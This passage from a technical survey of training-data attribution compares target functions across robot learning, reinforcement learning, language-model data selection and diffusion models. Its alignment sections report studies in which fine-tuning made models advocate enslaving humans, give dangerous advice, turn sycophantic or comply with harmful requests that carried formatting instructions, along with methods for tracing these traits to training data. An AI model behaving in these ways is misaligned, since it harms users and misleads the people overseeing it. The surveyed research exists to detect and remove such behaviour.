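Instead of a return, the target can be the loss on held-out demonstrations, which requires no rollouts. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) show in *Quality over Quantity* that this can work well. They score each step of a training demonstration by how closely its gradient matches that of the most similar step in a few successful validation demonstrations, then average these scores over the training demonstration.

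In simulation, half of the 200 training demonstrations were failures, and the method filtered out almost all of them. The resulting policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best alternative method. For a physical robot picking up a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%.

Lee and colleagues don't test their method against a return target, but they point out that if every rollout succeeds, weighting by return gives the same formula as the influence on the loss over those rollouts, apart from the sign. The targets differ when some rollouts fail, or when the robot's own successes look unlike the validation demonstrations. For example, held-out demonstrations of the box task would mostly show sliding, so a loss target would probably favour the strategy that fails. Agia and colleagues tried choosing data by policy loss, but left it out of their experiments because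 it performed poorly, and they give no numbers.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tests the underlying assumption with a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and compared 82 models on 930 physical rollouts. The main offline measure was action error, the average difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's on 25 held-out demonstrations. A negative correlation in the table means models with lower error succeeded more often.

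| Policy | Correlation of error with success | Expected from the amount of data alone | Among models with the same training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

More data reduces the error and increases success, which accounts for all the correlation in the first column. The last column matters more for attribution, because removing a few demonstrations leaves the amount of data almost unchanged. None of the correlations in that column is statistically significant, but they come from only a few models per amount of data, with about ten rollouts each, so the experiment could have missed a modest relationship.

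Much of the mismatch came from robots that never moved. This happened in 96% of rollouts for Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings and in 47% for SmolVLA. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, yet their errors differed by only about 1%. In rollouts where the arm did move, SmolVLA's error predicted success well (correlation −0.81), although this comparison again mixes models trained on different amounts of data.

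When Cowling cut the idle moments before the demonstrator's first movement from the training data, Diffusion Policy went from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. Neither offline measure had predicted the improvement. Using the loss on uncut held-out demonstrations as the target could therefore mislead attribution. The idle training frames would probably score as helpful, because they help the model predict the idle frames in the held-out set.

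Even the two offline measures can diverge. As Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA trained, their held-out loss rose to between two and five times its starting value, while their action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Their loss measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted action, not how good the final action is.

### Benchmark loss when accuracy is wanted

Language model developers often choose training data with the same kind of proxy. They take validation questions from a benchmark, compute the gradient of the loss on the reference answers, and keep the training examples whose gradients point in a similar direction. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) lists LESS and TracIn among the methods that work this way.

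The loss measures the probability the model assigns to a reference answer, while accuracy depends on the answers the model generates. Suppose a maths benchmark has 60-word reference solutions but grades only the final number. Training examples with the same layout as those solutions could lower the loss over all 60 words without improving the model's arithmetic. Examples that teach a different valid method could improve accuracy while making the reference solutions less probable.

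The loss can still work as a proxy for accuracy. When Ruis and colleagues removed documents that were influential for the loss, accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents. The experiment shows that targeting the loss finds some of the data that matters for accuracy, but not that targeting accuracy directly would find the same data.

Results from data selection have the same limitation. Researchers often judge a method by whether the data it selects improves benchmark performance. An improvement shows that the data was useful, but not that the loss was the right target. To test that, they would have to select equal amounts of data by influence on the loss and by influence on expected accuracy, then retrain on each.

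Whichever function the researcher differentiates, the target also depends on the validation examples. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which applies attribution to the reinforcement learning of language models, warns that noisy or poor validation examples make the influence scores less accurate.

### One action or the whole return

In online reinforcement learning, an agent collects its own training data. It acts for a while, updates its policy on what happened, and then collects new data with the new policy. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, attribute the change within a single round to the records that the agent has just collected. They use two targets:

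- action target = log π(a | s), for a chosen action a in a chosen situation s
- return target = E[log π(a | s) Â(s, a)], averaged over the records

Â is the agent's estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average action in that situation. The advantage serves as the score minus a baseline, so at the start of the round the gradient of the return target estimates the gradient of the expected return.

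The same record can have opposite signs for the action target and the return target. In a game where the agent crosses a frozen lake, some of the records most harmful to the return were ones where the agent moved away from the goal and wrongly gave that move a positive advantage. If that move were the action target, the same record would count as support, because training on it makes the move more likely.

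Hu and colleagues used the action target to study how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were ones where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came mostly from situations where the car was close behind another vehicle. By the end, most influence scores were near zero and the ranking was largely noise.

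They used the return target to drop harmful records before each update. Across six environments, the agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match the best performance of ordinary training. Dropping every record with a negative score often removed too many. In a moon-landing game, dropping the worst eighth of these records saved an average of 28% of the rounds, while dropping all of them saved only 9%. This is another case where the effect of removing a group of examples differs from the sum of their individual effects.

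The return target relies on the same advantage estimates that make some records harmful, but Hu and colleagues argue that errors in individual records mostly average out while the agent is improving. In one round of the driving task, filtering stopped helping when ordinary training got worse. The exact form of the target also matters. For a language model trained to be less toxic, weighting each whole output by its final advantage worked better than the return target, which ended up no better than ordinary training.

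A record's effect on the return can also change sign over time. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) follow a record's effect through later rounds and find moon-landing records that look harmful at first but help in the long run. Anyone using the return as a target therefore has to specify when to measure it as well as how. On two simulated locomotion tasks, the method in *RL-IF* reached an LDS of 0.19 and 0.22 over two rounds, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn.

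Some behaviour is broader than one action but narrower than the return. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music recommender that plays the same song for 10% of requests. No single play needs explaining, and the recommender may otherwise perform well. The paper proposes using any number computed from the policy as the target, such as the song's average probability over a fixed set of requests. Because the set is fixed, the target can be differentiated directly, without sampled rollouts. But if an agent's actions affect what it sees next, a fixed set can miss situations that only a changed policy would reach.

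## Alignment objectives as targets

Developers also want to trace traits such as cruelty, flattery or a readiness to give dangerous advice to training data. These traits have no reference answer and can appear in many wordings, so there are several reasonable ways to turn each one into a single number.

Most experiments on such traits study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, according to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). A model fine-tuned on insecure code advocated enslaving humans. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or financial advice has a similar effect.

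### Harmful advice as four targets

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on bad career advice, and it starts giving dangerous advice about health and safety too. When a user asks whether it is safe to scuba dive without training, it answers "Sure, just trust your instincts!" A good answer would be "I can't recommend that. Please take a course first."

Let x be the question, b the bad answer and a the good one. Four possible targets are:

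- loss on the bad answer = −log p(b | x)
- contrast = log p(b | x) − log p(a | x)
- projection on a concept direction = v · h(x, b)
- expected mark = E[R(y)]

Here h(x, b) is the model's activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the bad answer, and v is the concept direction. R(y) is a judge model's score for an answer y sampled from the model, with higher scores for more harmful answers. In practice, researchers average each target over many questions. Training examples that teach the model to give bad advice should lower the loss and raise the other three targets, but other kinds of examples can too.

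**Loss on bad answers.** An accurate article about diving can lower the loss on a bad answer about diving because it makes words about diving more probable. A harmless but breezy reply can lower the loss on a bad answer with a similar tone. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the average log-probability of collected answers to study a desirable trait, declining to answer unanswerable questions. One collected answer begins "I cannot provide a reliable answer". One of the supporting training examples is a reply to a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which begins "I cannot provide a social security number". The reply shares both the trait and the wording of the collected answer, and the score doesn't separate their effects.

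Contrasting the two answers cancels much of the diving vocabulary but leaves every other difference between them. In the example, the good answer opens like a refusal and the bad one is cheerful, so training data that makes the model more cheerful, or less likely to begin with "I can't", could score as promoting harm. A better pair would be two answers in the same tone that both give instructions, only one of them safe.

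**Projection on a concept direction.** This target doesn't depend on particular words, so a villain's speech or a threatening letter could count as influential. The direction may also capture tone or missing disclaimers if these accompanied the trait in the examples used to find the direction. The developer wants to know how likely the model is to write a harmful answer, but the text of the answer is fixed, so the projection measures only how the model represents it. Training a model to recognise threats might increase the projection without making the model more threatening.

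The **expected mark** covers whatever the model writes, and subtracting a baseline largely removes the effect of the question's subject (see the section on task scores). A cheerful training example can still score highly, but that score is correct if cheerfulness leads this model to give more harmful answers. Errors are likely to come from the judge, which may mark a blunt but safe answer as harmful, and from small samples in which the harmful answers happen to be the cheerful ones.

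Wording is a particular problem for refusals. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) measured refusal as the log-probability of "I can't", and added "I can't provide this." to the refusals in their training data so that they contained the measured phrase. The model they studied refused about 63% of harmful prompts, but the log-probability of "I can't" was very low even when it refused. They also fitted a linear model to predict this log-probability from the network's internal features. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the linear model identified refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

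### How Concept Influence replaces the loss

Kowal and colleagues use the target f = v · a(x), where v is a concept direction and a(x) is the activation at one layer for a query x. In the influence formula, the gradient of f replaces the query's loss gradient. The rest of the formula stays the same, although it appears in the paper without the minus sign. By the chain rule, ∇f = Jᵀv, where J contains the derivatives of the activation with respect to the parameters, so the query affects the score only through J.

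Parameters in layers after the one containing v therefore have no effect on f. Because the method approximates the curvature layer by layer, an example's effect on those later layers adds nothing to its score. Kowal and colleagues used directions at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. A training example that made Llama crueller only through the second half of the network would score zero.

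They also derive two cheaper methods from this formula:

1. Drop the curvature matrix. The score is then −vᵀ J Kᵀ g, where K contains the same derivatives as J for the training example, and g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation.
2. Replace J Kᵀ with the identity matrix, which leaves −v · g. This measures whether lowering the loss on the example would push its activation along v, and it no longer involves the query.
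3. Replace −g with the activation for the training response minus the activation for the model's own response to the same prompt. The result is the *projection difference*, a method from earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits.
4. Leave out the model's own response. The result is the *vector filter*, which is simply the projection of the training example on v.

Kowal and colleagues describe both as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. This seems generous, because steps 2 to 4 are not guaranteed to preserve the ranking. The vector filter also gives a high score to a response the model would already have written, although the model would learn little from it.

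### Retraining with Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. They used four fine-tuning datasets, each half benign and half bad. The bad halves contained political opinions with invented statistics, insecure code, dangerous medical advice, and wrong solutions to school maths problems, respectively. For the queries, they had a judge model rank the fine-tuned model's answers by how strongly they showed the trait, then used the top one or the top five.

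The main baseline was an ordinary influence function for the loss. It used the same curvature approximation as Concept Influence (EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC) and answers chosen in the same way, so the two differ only in their target. The other two baselines were the projection difference and the vector filter.

The researchers removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had a judge score its answers from 0 to 100 for the trait. For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Training on only the most influential 10–20% of the data could produce a more evil model than training on all of it. With insecure code, the model's evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the selected subset.

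The methods that need less compute did well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the dataset of maths mistakes. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference beat Concept Influence on opinions and medical advice, and both beat the loss on every dataset. The loss also did worse than the vector-based methods in Llama, although insecure code didn't make Llama misaligned, so there was no misalignment to trace in that case.

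Changing the target from the loss to the concept direction reordered much of the training data. On all four datasets except medical advice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45. Scoring time hardly changed: 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds for the loss and 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, not counting the curvature matrix. The projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57.

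To see why the rankings differ, Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once. The query was a reply that recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. The most influential features concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking when the target was the loss, and slavery, conspiracy theories and crime when it was the concept direction. Attribution with the loss picked up generic aspects of the reply, much as it favoured shared wording in the shutdown query from Grosse and colleagues.

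When Kowal and colleagues removed whole groups of examples by feature and retrained, Concept Influence also worked better than the loss, especially when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. This is better evidence than their finding that the top feature for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top feature for the loss. That ratio means little, because one score is a change in activation and the other a change in log-probability.

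The advantage was much smaller on OpenAssistant, which contains conversations written by people, 2–3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised Qwen2-7B's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When the researchers kept only the examples each method ranked safest, Concept Influence did slightly worse than the loss for very small selections and better above 10% of the data. The vector filter did best overall. With 5% of the data, it matched the instruction-following score of 67 from fine-tuning on all the conversations and kept the evil score at 0.8.

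Two features of the main experiment could make the concept direction look better than it is. The queries came from answers to the evaluation questions, so the scoring and the test were not fully separate. In addition, half of each dataset was benign, so a method can do well just by recognising bad examples. Tone alone could separate many of the medical answers, because the benign ones warn the user and recommend seeing a professional, while the bad ones confidently offer secret tricks.

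### The expected mark when every example is bad

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) removed that shortcut by using only bad advice in their training sets. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about careers, cars or education, then tried to identify which examples did the most damage.

Their target was the expected rating from a judge model, Qwen 3 32B, which scored how well each answer fitted human values from 0 to 9. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions from the fine-tuned model. From each answer's rating they subtracted the average for that question as a baseline, and they weighted the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the result. In the terms used here, a high influence score means a training example makes misaligned answers more likely.

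They then removed 20% of the career advice and retrained with 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order. An answer counted as misaligned if its rating was below 3.

| Career advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | about 47% |

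WildGuard is a model trained to detect harmful text. Removing the 20% that it considered most harmful made no significant difference.

When Paulo and colleagues divided the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a separate model on each, misalignment generally rose with influence, even in the middle of the ranking. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the most influential group raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points, and training on the least influential group lowered it by about 20. Part of this effect may reflect how well the examples teach the narrow task of giving bad career advice. Models trained on only the least influential 20% gave such advice slightly below 80% of the time, instead of about 95%.

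A separate experiment used an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two with an AUC of 0.9998 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.917 for influence scores. Yet removing the examples with the highest influence scores left the model slightly less misaligned, even though some of them were good advice. An example's effect on the model therefore doesn't depend only on how bad it looks.

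Influence scores also depend on the model. The rank correlation of scores between models was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, but some correlations were negative for careers and education. Retraining the same model with a different seed gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness alone can't explain the disagreement between models. Scores from one model still helped filter data for another, but a model's own scores generally worked best. Scores from a model in the same family had no clear advantage over scores from other families.

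To find out what makes an example influential, Paulo and colleagues had a judge model rate the training examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence, and the user's vulnerability. Influence was moderately correlated with wrongness and overconfidence. One of the most influential examples tells a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have been an undercover agent. One of the least influential recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but not outrageous.

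Choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. The researchers don't have a convincing explanation and suggest that another property, or a combination of properties, may matter more. A plausible reason is that a text's influence depends on which model is trained on it, but its rubric rating doesn't. The rating also can't reflect what a model has already learned, so training on a highly rated example may change the model little.

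The same judge scored both the target and the final test, so any quirks in its ratings would affect both. This is less of a concern because its ratings correlated at about 0.9 with another judge's. Computing influence from only half of the questions gave similar results on the full set, and scores from one type of question also predicted misalignment on the other types.

### Persona features and web documents

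Vetter and colleagues used SAE features as their targets. They fine-tuned copies of four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, some on harmful advice and others on good advice from the same field, and looked for features whose activity differed between the two groups. They then tested about 30 features per model by steering, or adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text.

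Steering with about a fifth of these features induced misalignment. The strongest, which responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode, made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. The size of a feature's change during fine-tuning didn't predict how well steering with it would work.

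Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. This method resembles the vector filter, with an SAE feature as the concept direction. The top documents often described fictional villains, domination or manipulation. When they fine-tuned models on each feature's top 1,000 documents, 21 of the 23 features became more active.

However, fine-tuning on the selected documents, paired with suitable prompts, did not produce the trait. Across three features, at most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. Fine-tuning worked better when another language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. At the same learning rate, these made 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers inspired by random documents. The subject matter contributed,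 but the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style seems to have mattered too.

Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational because they don't know whether these documents were in the models' original training data and couldn't afford to repeat pretraining without them.

### A probe for preference data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies a concept direction to an unintended effect of training. After DPO (training on preferred and rejected responses, described in the section on contrasts), OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. For example, it refused to write a false message about a competitor, but often wrote one when the request added "no more than 50 words".

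Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. It ran both responses to each prompt through the pre-DPO model, subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful response, and averaged these differences into one direction. For each training pair, it similarly subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. The pair's attribution score was the cosine similarity between this difference and the direction.

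As a check, Goodfire steered the earlier model along this direction. The model complied with more harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction, so the direction captured more than a general willingness to comply. Goodfire then retrained on edited data and tested the result on 120 prompts from real users:

- Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%.
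- Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced them by 78%.
- Removing all the pairs with responses from four of the 20 models that had written the data reduced them by 84%.

The probe did better at 30,000 pairs than both a gradient-based method, which used pairs of harmful and harmless answers as its queries, and a judge that rated toxicity. At the smallest removal size, both did better than the probe. The probe cost about $30 to run, against $320 for the gradients and $500 for the judge. These methods differ in more than their targets, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a projection is a better target than a contrast.

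### When no small set of examples is responsible

The same kind of probe failed on sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 60,000 training pairs did not reduce sycophancy, even though the probe's direction came from the layer with the strongest causal effect. The experiment departed from Goodfire's method by computing each response's activations in the version of the model that wrote it. The paper's explanation is that sycophancy is spread across the data instead of coming from a small group of examples.

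Rosser and Lee found this for several other behaviours in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026). They first checked their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method removed half of the data before retraining.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Share of the bad advice removed |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 18.7% | – |
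| Random | 13.9% | 50% |
| EK-FAC influence | 12.2% | 71% |
| Change in activations | 6.1% | 68% |
| Probe | 2.7% | 76% |
| Judge model | 0.0% | 97% |

The judge did best because it could recognise bad financial advice and remove nearly all of it, but this ability wouldn't help if every example were bad. The middle rows fit the finding that bad examples are not equally harmful, since the activation method removed slightly less bad advice than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment. EK-FAC's weak result conflicts with Paulo and colleagues' mixed-data experiment. The models, data and targets all differed, so it's hard to say why.

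Rosser and Lee then studied habits that OLMo 3 picks up when it becomes a chat assistant, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. Whichever method they used, removing the top 10% or 25% of examples generally worked no better than removing examples at random, and refusal was the only clear exception. Only about 0.2% of the documents mentioned feelings or concerns being valid, yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say this less often. Even stripping the bold markers from every document didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

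Training only on coding problems also brought out many of these habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant persona, which almost any chat data would bring out. If so, a failed removal experiment doesn't show that the target was wrong, because the target may describe the behaviour well even though no small part of the fine-tuning data is responsible for it.

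### Tracing behaviour in online reinforcement learning

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a test of attribution in online reinforcement learning. The correct attribution is known because the experimenter planted the cause. Qwen2.5-1.5B was first given ten examples that linked the nonsense word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT", then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, about half of its attempts could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". A good attribution method should find the attempts that earned the bonus.

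In a similar earlier setup, Nautiyal removed the rewarded attempts and retrained. The share of test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random attempts changed nothing. This confirms that the planted cause was real, but it doesn't test the attribution scores.

The table shows how precisely each ranking picked out the rewarded attempts in three training runs.

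| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method with a target | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient length, no target | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The methods with a target no longer look successful when we compare them with gradient length, which ignores the behaviour. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if every attempt at it earns the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ, so steps with rewarded attempts tended to have large gradients. All attempts within a step shared one gradient in this test, so we could use the scores to identify which steps had trained the model, but not which attempts had taught it the behaviour.

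A second test computed a separate gradient for each response. It used new responses from a saved version of each model and measured how often a method ranked a response with QZXBT above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. By then, 82–93% of responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Ranking responses by average token log-probability therefore worked at least as well as any gradient method.

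After a correction for this, the similarity between a response's gradient and the target's gradient gave 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs. A new sample of responses from the second model lowered its result from 0.62 to 0.53. A researcher with only one run and one sample could have reported either success or failure.

The wording around the target also mattered. Nautiyal compared the gradient for the QZXBT tokens in real responses with the gradients for two versions of the target. The cosine similarities were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 when the target placed QZXBT at the start of an artificial reply, and 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 when it used QZXBT where the model wrote it. Some similarity is unsurprising in the second case, because both gradients come from the same token in similar contexts, but the comparison shows that an artificial answer can be a poor query for a behaviour that occurs elsewhere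 in a response.

These results cover one small model, one algorithm and a nonsense word that a text search could find. They don't contradict Hu and colleagues, who used attribution to drop harmful records and measured whether the agent learned faster. The results suggest comparing any attribution score in this setting with gradient length and average log-probability, over several runs.

### Does the concept direction cause the trait?

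The main objection to concept directions is that a direction may correlate with a trait without producing it. If the harmful answers used to find the direction were more confident than the safe ones, the direction may partly represent confidence. Removing the highest-scoring training examples could make a model's answers less confident but just as harmful.

Steering partly answers this objection because it shows whether moving the activations along the direction produces the trait, but it doesn't test the training examples. For example, Vetter and colleagues found that steering with the features caused misalignment and that training on the web documents strengthened those features. Yet training on the documents didn't reliably cause misalignment.

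An example can also express a trait strongly when the model has little more to learn from it. Luo and colleagues found a direction for unanswerable questions and selected the training examples with the highest projections onto it. Rewriting the responses in these examples to decline to answer had little effect, probably because many of them already did. Rewriting examples selected by influence on the log-probability target worked much better.

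However, that success doesn't show that the original responses caused the behaviour. When Luo and colleagues deleted the examples at either end of the influence ranking or doubled their weight, the effects were inconsistent and sometimes had the wrong sign. They changed only 2.5% of the data at a time, so noise may have hidden some real effects.

To test an attribution, researchers have to retrain without the examples it identifies and then measure the behaviour independently. That means grading the model's answers to new questions, ideally with a judge that played no part in choosing the target. A lower projection on the concept direction wouldn't be enough. The table shows how close the main studies came to this test and whether they also compared targets while keeping the method fixed.

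| Study | Retraining and behavioural test | Targets compared with the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | Yes, but the queries came from the evaluation answers | Loss and concept direction |
| Paulo and colleagues | Yes, including a check with fewer questions in the target | None, only different sets of questions |
| Goodfire | Yes, with separate prompts from real users | None |
| Rosser and Lee | Yes, for emergent misalignment and seven other behaviours | None |
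| Luo and colleagues | Yes, with separate test questions | None |
| Vetter and colleagues | Fine-tuned on the documents, but did not remove them from pretraining | None |
| Nautiyal | Only for the planted cause, in an earlier setup | Versions of a token target, without retraining |

Only Kowal and colleagues both changed the target while holding everything else fixed and retrained models using the resulting rankings. Their results favour a concept direction over the loss on a few bad answers, at least for emergent misalignment. It remains unclear whether the direction would also beat a contrast or an expected score. Both of these can cancel much of the irrelevant subject matter that distorted the loss-based rankings.

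## When a substitute function predicts the target better

For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, researchers have found that differentiating a substitute function can predict how the loss changes with the training data more accurately than differentiating the loss itself. This is surprising because the loss, unlike accuracy, has a usable gradient, so it would not seem to need a substitute.

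A substitute function can predict the target better than the target's own gradient only if the curvature matrix or the gradient is inexact, or if the change in the data is not very small.

### The diffusion loss and the probability of an image

During training, a program takes an image x, picks a random step t (usually between 1 and 1,000) and mixes the image with random noise ε. At low steps the image is almost intact, and at high steps almost nothing of it remains. The network receives the noisy image xₜ and predicts the noise. If ε̂ is this prediction, the loss is

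loss(x) = E‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

averaged over steps and noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

A language model gives the probability of a text directly, but a diffusion model can reach the same image through many sequences of noisy images. The image's probability is a sum over all of them, so researchers usually use a lower bound on its logarithm instead, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The ELBO adds up the same prediction errors as the loss, with a minus sign and different weights. With a common noise schedule, the ELBO gives the first step about 90 times the weight of step 500, whereas the loss weights all steps equally.

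### D-TRAK

The puzzle goes back to *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023). They applied TRAK to a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 small photographs of cars and horses. The target was the loss on a query image. To compute the LDS, they trained three models on each of 64 random halves of the data and averaged the loss over the three.

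They first used gradients of the loss, then tried other functions, including the squared norm of the predicted noise, ‖ε̂‖², which doesn't depend on the noise actually added. The table gives the LDS as a percentage for images held out of training, and the columns show how many steps they used to estimate each gradient.

| Function differentiated | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
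| Loss | 10.66 | 19.50 | 22.42 |
| ELBO | 8.46 | 9.07 | 13.19 |
| Squared norm of the prediction | 24.78 | 30.81 | 32.37 |
| Average of the predicted values | 24.91 | 29.15 | 30.39 |
| Largest predicted value, ignoring sign | 5.22 | 11.54 | 22.25 |

The squared norm with 10 steps scored higher than the loss with 1,000. It also scored higher on images that the model had generated, by 23.94 to 15.46 with 1,000 steps. Zheng and colleagues call the resulting method D-TRAK and found similar gains on the full CIFAR-10, photographs of faces and paintings.

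D-TRAK replaces the function in the training gradients and the curvature matrix as well as in the query gradient, so these results don't show that the squared norm gives a better query gradient.

The two gradients are very similar in form:

∇loss = E[2(ε̂ − ε)ᵀ∇ε̂]

∇‖ε̂‖² = E[2ε̂ᵀ∇ε̂]

To see what happens between them, Zheng and colleagues used

E[2(ηε̂ − (1 − η)ε)ᵀ∇ε̂]

and varied η from 0 to 1. At η = 1 this is the gradient of the squared norm, and at η = 0.5 it is half the gradient of the loss. The loss did worst of all, and the LDS rose towards both ends.

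The two ends, η = 0 and η = 1, should give similar scores if the model predicts the noise well. At η = 0, the factor in front of ∇ε̂ is −2ε, which is then close to −2ε̂, the negative of the factor at η = 1. D-TRAK multiplies a query gradient by a training gradient, so the two minus signs cancel. The experiment therefore suggests a single problem, which is worst when the predicted noise and the true noise nearly cancel.

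Zheng and colleagues also removed the 1,000 training images with the highest scores, retrained the model and regenerated 60 images from the same starting noise. On CIFAR-2, the median pixel distance from the original image was 8.97 with D-TRAK and 5.90 with TRAK. On faces, the distances were 15.07 and 11.02, respectively. These tests show that D-TRAK finds training images that affect the generated picture, but they provide less evidence about the loss, which they didn't measure.

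Some of the reported accuracy depends on tuning. Both methods add a constant, known as damping, to the diagonal of the curvature matrix, and Zheng and colleagues chose the constant that gave the highest LDS. They treated both methods alike, so the comparison is fair. But tuning this way requires dozens of retrained models, and someone without them may get worse results.

### Proxies for the probability of an image

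An artist may want to know whether a model would have been less likely to generate a certain picture without the artist's work. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, consider three proxies for the probability of an image:

- the diffusion loss on the image
- the ELBO
- the probability of the particular sequence of noisy images through which the model generated it

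Mlodozeniec and colleagues also changed the curvature matrix. TRAK builds its matrix from products of loss gradients, which contain the error ε̂ − ε. Their matrix comes from treating the network as linear and keeping the exact curvature of the squared error, so it depends on ∇ε̂ but not on the true noise ε. They approximate it layer by layer with EK-FAC.

With the loss as the target, this method and the ordinary loss gradient beat D-TRAK in every setting tested. The substitute's advantage in the original experiments therefore depended on the rest of the D-TRAK method.

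With the ELBO as the target, however, a substitute again predicted better. Mlodozeniec and colleagues changed only the query gradient and kept the curvature matrix and the training gradients the same, which makes this a cleaner test of a substitute than D-TRAK. The gradient of the loss predicted changes in the ELBO better than the ELBO's own gradient did. It also better predicted changes in the log-probability itself, which they could calculate for a deterministic version of the model.

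Since the loss and the ELBO combine the same errors with different weights, Mlodozeniec and colleagues examined each step separately. They found that the gradient at a noisier step could often predict the change in error at a less noisy step, sometimes much better than that step's own gradient. Steps 200 to 500 seemed to be good substitutes for others. This helps explain the ELBO result, because the ELBO puts so much weight on the first few steps, but it doesn't explain why those steps' own gradients predict so badly.

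The probability of an image may also be a poor target for the more basic reason that it barely changes with the training subset. When the training set was large enough, models trained on different subsets gave each generated image almost the same log-probability and almost always ranked pairs of images in the same order. The same was true of the loss and the ELBO, and from the same starting noise the models generated nearly identical pictures.

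If a target hardly changes no matter which random half of the data is removed, gradients have very little variation to predict. Removing a carefully chosen set of images could still affect the target. But if an artist's work makes up a tiny part of a huge training set, removing it may have no measurable effect on the probability of any picture.

### Measuring the change in the prediction

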